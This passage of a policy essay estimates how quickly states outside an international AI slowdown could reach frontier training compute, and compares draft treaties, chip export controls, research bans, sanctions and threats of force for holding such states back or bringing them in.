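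For a state limited by money, improving hardware raises r from 3 to about 4.2 in the slow case and from 10 to about 14 in the fast one. The chips for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP cost about $3.6 billion today. After three years, the chips for the same capability would cost about $47 million in the slow case and $1.3 million in the fast one. A state that cannot buy new chips gets none of the hardware gain except what it can get from smuggled chips.

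### Several sites and borrowed models

So far the model treats all of a state's chips as one machine. The chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and the links between cities are much slower than those inside a building. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train by itself for a while and then averaging the results. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters this way, using machines on three continents. Frontier models are far larger, and it is unclear how well the method works at that scale.

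The formula gives a limit on how much this could matter. Microsoft planned to put at least 20,000 chips in Sweden, across three sites. If only one site's share of about 6,700 can work on a run, Sweden comes within reach of the frontier a year later at r = 3, and about six months later at r = 10, than if all three sites can work together. If the sites can work together but waste half of their computing power, the delay compared with no waste is about seven and a half months at r = 3 and under four at r = 10. Good methods for training across sites would therefore bring countries with many middle-sized data centres, such as Sweden, within reach sooner, but would hardly affect Malaysia, where one site is already large enough. They would also make violations harder to find, since inspectors could no longer look for a single very large building.

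Open-weight models could shorten the wait by more. If a published model already contains a fraction f of the computation that the target needs, and continued training simply adds to it, the wait falls by ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(r) years. At r = 10, a state saves under four months if half of the computation is already done, and a year if nine-tenths is.

Which of these applies depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, according to Scher and colleagues, so either would supply only about 1% of a target of 5 × 10^26. Newer open-weight models trail the closed ones by only a few months and must have taken much more computing power to train. The formula may also be too generous, because continuing to train someone else's model doesn't always work as well as a fresh run with better methods. If any developer published a model at the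 target level, everyone could have it the same day, and Pilz and colleagues treat such releases as a way around the need for computing power. The arrival times would therefore hold only if the slowdown stopped participants from publishing new models near the frontier.

### Talent

Large training runs are hard to engineer, and Pilz and colleagues note that plenty of computing power does not guarantee a strong model. Neither their formula nor the one above accounts for this.

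The simplest correction is for the age of a team's methods. A team whose methods are a year behind the best waits a year longer, whatever the value of r. The estimate cited earlier, that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the computation they need for the same capability, would add 1.8 years for the weakest developers at r = 10 and 3.7 years at r = 3. This is larger than any other correction here.

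It also changes which states come first. Malaysia and Indonesia have chips but few people who have trained large models, so they would probably need a foreign company to bring its staff. Switzerland and Britain have the people but, on the known figures, only a few thousand chips. By chips alone, Britain would come within reach of the frontier after 1.3 years at r = 10, but it might well do so before Malaysia could without foreign help. The UAE is the most worrying case for the first year because it has a state-backed developer and will soon have a large site.

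A rich government could shorten these delays by hiring a few experienced people from a paused company, who would bring most of the missing methods.

### What happens to a fixed threshold

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It also forbids keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The formula shows how long these limits would remain meaningful.

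At r = 3, the computation needed for a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today falls 243-fold in five years, to about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 95 chip-days, or 16 chips running for six days. The run would need no approval and would fit on the largest cluster allowed without monitoring. At r = 10, the same capability drops below the approval limit after two years, and 16 chips could then complete the run in about two weeks.

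Developers would be able to match models trained with slightly more compute than the ban allows even sooner, while staying within the limit. At r = 3, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with 10^24 FLOP after 15 months, and at r = 10 after 7 months.

The draft allows the parties to lower the thresholds every year. But to hold the capability constant for five years at r = 3, they would have to require approval for any run above 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is one H100 working for about a day. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall below a single H100, and very many businesses and universities have that much computing power. The number of states that had signed would then no longer matter much, because even a government that wanted to comply could not see what was running inside its own borders.

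This is the strongest reason for the draft's restrictions on research, which aim to lower r. If they lowered r to 1.5, training that needs 10^24 operations at the start, the ban's threshold, would still need about 1.3 × 10^23 five years later, or 16 chips running for about six months. States outside the agreement could ignore the restrictions.

### Do the late arrivals reach the frontier?

Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance each year, which helps all developers, including those who invest most. Tucker and colleagues made the same distinction for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), where better methods let a developer match an old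 result with less data or get a better result from the same data.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that if everyone has equal access to better methods, the largest investors stay ahead and find each new capability first, while smaller developers reach levels the leaders have already passed. Large investors have also increased their spending faster than others, which widens the gap. The state with 20,000 chips, for example, can match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP after about a year at r = 6. But Pilz and colleagues report that the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and at that rate the leaders would by then be training with 2 × 10^27 FLOP. The state's largest run would be 23 times smaller than the leaders', compared with six times smaller at the start of the year.

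The better a slowdown works, the more of this protection it removes. If the participants agree not to go beyond a certain capability, they give up the performance effect, while newcomers keep the access effect. Pilz and colleagues describe something similar for tasks with a natural ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and smaller developers could catch up. A binding limit on capability creates the same kind of ceiling artificially, so newcomers who reach the limit are at the frontier.

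The answer changes if the slowdown limits only the size of training runs, because participants could keep improving their methods. A state with fewer chips than the cap allows could not catch up by using the same methods. With 20,000 chips against a cap of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would stay about six times behind in training compute for as long as its chip stock was frozen, but it would still reach today's frontier on the date in the table. The participants' relative lead is enough if they mainly fear losing an advantage over a rival, but not if they fear anyone at all having a certain capability, such as designing a biological weapon.

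Another fear is that somebody will go past the level where the participants stopped. This would take longer than the tables show, because the slower frontier rate applies beyond that level. Suppose the dangerous level needs ten times as much computation as today's best models. A state with 20,000 chips would catch up with today's best in 0.8 years at r = 10, then need another 1.3 years at r = 6 or 2.1 years at r = 3, for a total of two to three years. A state with 1,000 chips would need between three and four years, or slightly more.

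Those estimates are probably too long for a state that can buy chips and too short for one without experienced developers. They also assume that capability rises smoothly with computation. Pilz and colleagues warn that particular abilities can appear abruptly even while measured performance improves steadily, so a state might reach a dangerous level earlier than a calculation in FLOP would suggest.

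Pilz and colleagues want governments and leading developers to use the time before the newcomers arrive to prepare, for example by having the strongest models find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Participants in a slowdown could do this with the models they already have, but they would lose the usual advantage of defending with a model better than the attacker's. Pilz and colleagues think that in biology even a superior model might not help the defender much.

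## Can states that stay outside be held back or brought in?

A coalition that included both the United States and China could probably hold back almost any other state for a few years. It could persuade most of them to join by offering chips and computing power. No one has similar leverage over China, which can make its own chips and can hurt the countries that cut it off. China would have to choose to join, and people disagree about whether American pressure makes that more likely.

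### Three proposals for who has to join

Scher and colleagues published the most detailed draft agreement in November 2025. Its executive council would begin with only the United States and China, but every state could join the agreement. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents on their soil, and would open those clusters to inspectors. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only training methods on an approved list.

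The draft also covers existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. Members would forbid anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.

The council acts only by consensus, even to order surprise inspections. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, while smaller members could not. To make up for this, each of the two would gather its own intelligence to check on the other. France or India might still resent the arrangement, and Scher and colleagues accept that strong states will join only if it suits their interests.

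A second plan starts without either superpower. Its premise is that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor make the superpowers stop, so at present their best option is to ally with one of them and hope that it respects their sovereignty afterwards. Middle powers would instead form a coalition that takes effect once its members have at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Members would adopt verification rules like those in the MIRI draft and stop trading AI hardware and services with outsiders. They would agree in advance on the penalty for each breach, so that no member faces retaliation alone.

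The population condition is harder to meet. The European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and South Korea produce more than a quarter of world output but have only about 9% of the world's people. The EU and India together would meet both conditions, though only narrowly on GDP. Neither condition involves chips, so the coalition could take effect without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, and it would then have much less to withhold from states outside it.

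Belfield asks for far less. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The state would have to know about large training runs on its soil and assess their risks, but it would not have to stop them. He proposes building the agreement in stages, starting with a registry of numbered chips, then records of who holds each chip and random audits, and finally security features on the chips themselves.

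This would not slow anyone down by itself, but a later slowdown could build on its list of chips and an established practice of inspecting them. China would gain little from it, since American rules already keep Chinese companies from buying the best chips. Belfield also concedes that his case would be much weaker if training became significantly more efficient or developers learned to train across scattered sites. Developers have made progress on both since he wrote in 2024.

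| | Scher and colleagues | Middle-power plan | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The United States and China | States with 20% of world GDP and population | States that already control chip exports |
| What members accept | A cap on training, monitored chips, limits on research | Similar verification, plus joint penalties | Certified regulation of frontier AI |
| What outsiders lose | AI chips and the tools to make them | Trade in AI, and in the end all trade | Imports of advanced chips |

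The two stricter plans would use much the same levers on states that refuse. Most of the levers work better on a state with few chips than on China:

| Lever | State with few chips | China |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips | Strong at first, weaker as methods improve | Slows it but cannot stop it |
| Banning help to foreign projects | Strong | Weak |
| Limiting research among members | Slow but lasting | Weak while China stays out |
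| Offering shared computing power | Good, if the state mainly wants AI services | Weak, though access to chips would count |
| Trade penalties | Strong on open economies | Costly to both sides |
| Threatening force | Credible but dangerous | Not credible |

### Refusing to sell chips

Members of the MIRI agreement would not sell outsiders AI chips or the machines for making them. They would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, the kind found in phones and laptops. If the coalition withheld that permission, the limit on AI would become close to a ban on modern electronics for outsiders. Outsiders could still rent AI chips inside member states, under the watch of inspectors, but Scher and colleagues would consider ending that as well.

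The chips a state already has are harder to deal with. MIRI correctly expects outsiders' stocks to shrink as chips break and age, but if methods improve quickly, this delays a state by only a few months, as the estimates of arrival times showed. If China joined the agreement, smuggling would probably be a smaller problem than it is now, because China would no longer be the main customer.

Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* calls the results of denying chips to China "patchy" but not an outright failure. According to The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, the controls bought time but also pushed Chinese companies towards self-reliance and more efficient methods. Two analysts it interviewed thought efficiency had limits. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project said that a developer at the frontier needs both efficient methods and raw computing power. James Sanders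 of CNAS expected China to remain a "fast follower" for as long as the United States dominates in computing power. Keeping China in that position wouldn't sustain a slowdown, because a fast follower soon reaches the point where everyone else stopped.

Investors reacted immediately to the American rule of November 2026 on rented chips. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that an index of Hong Kong technology shares fell 13% in two weeks, led by Alibaba, which had rented computing power from Megaspeed. An opinion column, Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, cites a Reuters report that tighter controls on chips and distillation were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. That seems too soon for the controls to have affected models, since a training run takes months.

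Lithography machines give other states more leverage over China, but it takes longer to work. In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft argues for ending sales of immersion machines, the most advanced type that China can still buy. China imported about 90 of them a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of the number ASML exported. At that rate, it could approach or match American production of AI chips within a decade. Like other controls on chipmaking tools, a ban would do little in the first year.

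### People and research

A state with few chips usually has few experienced developers too, and a coalition can make it harder for that state to recruit them from member countries. Under the MIRI draft, members would make it illegal for their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved abroad to do such research would risk arrest.

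The group of researchers that matters is small. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to the papers and announcements of six leading models, and guess that the top companies employ about 5,000 such researchers. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant training budget. Governments could pay these people to stay rather than move to states outside the agreement. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre found peaceful work for Soviet weapons scientists, and MIRI proposes funding safer research posts for former AI developers.

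None of this would hold China back much, since Chinese companies trained three of the six models.

The US government can quickly cut off foreign access to a model. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a private letter restricting access from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States. The model was offline within a day, for Americans as well, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. The same powers could stop outsiders from distilling members' models, but they could also cut off members' own users, as happened here.

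The research ban is the most disputed part of the draft. It covers research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. None of this would bind states that stay outside, but the ban would slow them too, because they depend on methods that the leaders publish.

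There are good reasons to object to a ban on publishing. The knowledge is already widespread, and Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach unnoticed. American courts might also strike down the ban. The closest precedent is the doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that doctrine is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*. The history of encryption is also discouraging, because the program PGP spread around the world from 1991 even though the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996.

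Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that without a ban, methods would improve until people could train a dangerous model on home computers, and governments would then have to monitor home computers. They also think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending funding and publication would have a large effect even if enforcement were poor.

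This seems right for a halt of many years, but in a one-year slowdown the ban would have large drawbacks and little benefit. The comparison with encryption is also weaker than it looks, because one programmer could write PGP on a home computer, whereas AI developers often need large training runs to find out whether a method works, and monitored chips would reveal those runs.

### Shared computing and trade

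MIRI would rather turn outsiders into members than punish them. Under its proposal, members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would give poorer ones technical and financial help. Cost is an obstacle for small states, which have little intelligence capacity and would have to help monitor the states that stayed out. The United States and China would pay for most of this in the early years.

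Most governments want AI services and have no plans to build a frontier model, so the coalition's offer of access covers most of what they would give up. The offer would not satisfy a government that wants its own model for independence, because the coalition could withdraw access at any time.

For China, the equivalent reward is chips. Under the draft, members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another, so if China joined, it could expect to buy Nvidia's best chips for monitored data centres. The council would have to consent to each sale of chipmaking machines, because a member could build factories with them and then leave. This arrangement conflicts with Amodei's wish to keep the export controls.

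MIRI would also ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out. Otherwise, companies in those states could undercut members' companies by skimping on safety, and members' companies would lobby their governments to leave. The ban would hurt an outsider that depends on trade, since the United States and China make up over 40% of the world economy.

Sanctions are less reliable against a government that will accept poverty. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as models for dealing with such states, but North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons under heavy sanctions. Pressure worked better on Iran, which accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from most UN sanctions, but that deal lasted only until the United States left it in 2018.

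### Force

As a last resort, the MIRI draft lets any member sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a project that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not the state hosting it has joined. The attacker would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat was over. It could not take territory or try to change the government. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

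A large data centre is easy to find and damage, so a threat to damage one would be credible against a weaker state, but not against China, which has nuclear weapons.

Many international lawyers would reject the legal basis. The UN Charter protects self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the draft extends this to pre-emptive action against a training run. The middle-power plan has the same problem because it treats the most dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack. Powerful states could also abuse the provision. The executive council would review each attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China, the two states most able to attack others, could block a finding against itself.

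MIRI's *Summary* replies that states which understand the danger may attack even without an agreement, and that an agreement gives them inspections and a way to settle disputes first. Scher and colleagues add that a clearly stated threat deters better than an implied one. These are fair answers to the charge that the draft invites war, but not to the concern about abuse.

A wider objection to coercion is that governments could use chip tracking and researcher monitoring to repress their own people. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but think the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off will worry more about the repression.

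### The threat to throttle China

In October 2026, Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed a different use of American pressure. They expect China to refuse a deal that keeps it in second place, so they argue that Washington must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's chip supply to win a deal that binds both sides.

If Beijing expects to catch up without a deal, it will refuse a freeze that would prevent this. A credible threat to its chip supply makes refusing less attractive, and Washington could then withdraw the threat in return for a joint slowdown. So far, American governments have used chip controls to stay ahead and have kept them out of the AI talks.

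The gap in computing power supports the idea that outside states can be held back or brought in. In *The Lithography Lever*, Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk puts the US total at more than 30 million H100-equivalents in October 2026. China has about 1 million H100-equivalents in Chinese-designed chips and rents almost another million abroad. The American figure is well above what Epoch's January estimate implies, but either figure gives the United States a very large lead. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire argues that the United States has "escalation dominance" in a trade war, meaning that it can keep raising the stakes to a level China cannot match.

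Recent experience suggests that China can resist economic pressure. China retaliated so effectively in the 2025 trade war that President Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the later loosening of chip controls to fear of more disruption to trade.

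It is also unclear how much Beijing minds losing American chips. In January 2026, the United States agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, with a 25% tariff on each shipment (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than 2 million, but the Chinese government indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. A threat to withhold chips may therefore worry companies such as Alibaba more than it worries the government. Withholding lithography machines would be a stronger threat, because China has no good substitute for them yet.

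Washington would have to convince Beijing that it would lift its chip export controls if China signed and keep them if China did not. If Beijing expects the controls to continue either way, they give it no reason to sign. The United States tightened its controls in 2022, loosened them in December 2025 and tightened them again in November 2026. A bill before Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, would let lawmakers block individual export licences and would ban sales of chips more powerful than the H200. If it passed, the president could not offer China the best chips on his own authority.

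A threat could also confirm many Chinese officials' suspicion that AI safety is "another name for holding China back", as a column in Jewish World Review puts it. The column argues that Beijing takes AI risks seriously, and that the difficulty is overcoming this suspicion. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist describes telling a counterpart in Beijing how the United States and the Soviet Union had moved towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union".

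Offering to lift controls looks more useful than threatening to tighten them, because the offer gives China something it cannot get by refusing and doesn't require Washington to win another trade war. The threat adds to the offer only while China cannot replace foreign machines, probably for several more years.

Shared fear could do more than either. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* notes that American and Russian nuclear talks achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the first agreements came nine months later. Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience, and CFR thinks Beijing is far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to agree that humans must control nuclear weapons.

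Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that leaders should not need a crisis to stop racing, because each country has its own reason to stop, whatever it thinks of the other. A country that races because superintelligence would give decisive military power should also expect its rival to see the danger and respond, which makes war more likely. The race also raises the risk that the winner loses control of the system it builds.

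MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) makes a similar case from history. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and Britain allied with the Soviet Union against Germany. MIRI concedes that critics could call the threat from AI neither clear nor external. That seriously weakens the comparison, because the wartime allies all knew who was attacking them.

### Could the chip-making states act alone?

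The Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea control most of the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. If they refused to supply anyone who did not accept a cap on training, American developers would still have their existing chips, which are more than enough for training runs of today's size.

An embargo by the four states could stop most of the growth in American computing power. The world's stock of computing power has been growing 2.6-fold a year, or about 1.4 doublings. If each doubling adds a little over three months of progress, as the Institute for Progress's estimate implies, American developers would lose about four and a half months of progress a year. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues suggests a slightly larger effect, since just under half of the usual improvement came from bigger training runs. An embargo would therefore slow American progress by between a third and a half,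 and by less if factories in Arizona and Texas kept running.

The embargo might also narrow the American lead over China, which makes more of its own chips, so Washington would probably treat it as a hostile act. Washington could cut off the American tools, spare parts and software that the chip factories need, and the Californian light sources that ASML needs. It could also question its military commitments to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which all depend on American help against China or North Korea. These steps would hurt the American chip supply too, but the four states would have more to lose and would probably give in first.

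Middle powers would do better as part of a larger group. Supporters of the middle-power plan expect its trade restrictions to hurt outsiders more as the coalition grows, until one superpower joins to isolate the other. They admit that this has to happen early, because a government that believed superintelligence was close might accept any economic loss to get there first. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* also gives middle powers, including Europe, Canada and Australia, the job of building safety frameworks. But it adds that they must work closely with Silicon Valley, which limits how hard they can push.

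There is a precedent for Taiwan taking part in such schemes without joining a treaty. It is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the inspection agency.

### Why every country in the end, and why fewer can start

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and most people count it as a success. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could kill everyone, so an AI treaty with four such failures would be worthless. They therefore want a halt to cover every country, and they expect a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement to last only a couple of years.

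States that stay out can also weaken an agreement without building anything dangerous themselves. MIRI notes that members could secretly move research to these states, and that a few researchers emigrating there would help them greatly. Other governments might then hesitate to join.

MIRI still thinks partial adoption can work for a time if the states with large chip stocks take part. Outsiders would then have few chips and no way to make advanced ones, and would find it hard to hide a large project. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure whether agencies could find sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

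These detection limits imply a rough date at which partial adoption stops being safe. The table shows how long it would be until a site of each size could match a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within 100 days. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of arrival times, except that the last column assumes research limits have slowed improvement in methods to 1.5-fold a year.

| Smallest site that agencies can find | Methods improve 10-fold a year | 3-fold | 1.5-fold |
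|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 2.1 years | 4.3 years | 12 years |

Until then, an outsider trying to match today's frontier in 100 days would need a site that the coalition could probably find. Slower progress in methods gains more time than better detection. This is another reason to limit research in a long halt, although outsiders with capable researchers could still improve their methods faster than the last column assumes.

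Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Other states would join as the rules became stricter.

A member that leaves could be more dangerous than a state that never joined, because members would hold most of the world's chips. The draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must give up its large clusters or disable them. A government leaving in order to race would have good reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues suggest installing switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, using chips that stop working unless several states renew their licences, or placing clusters in third countries that could confiscate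 them. Members would have to adopt any of these while they still trusted one another enough to agree on it.
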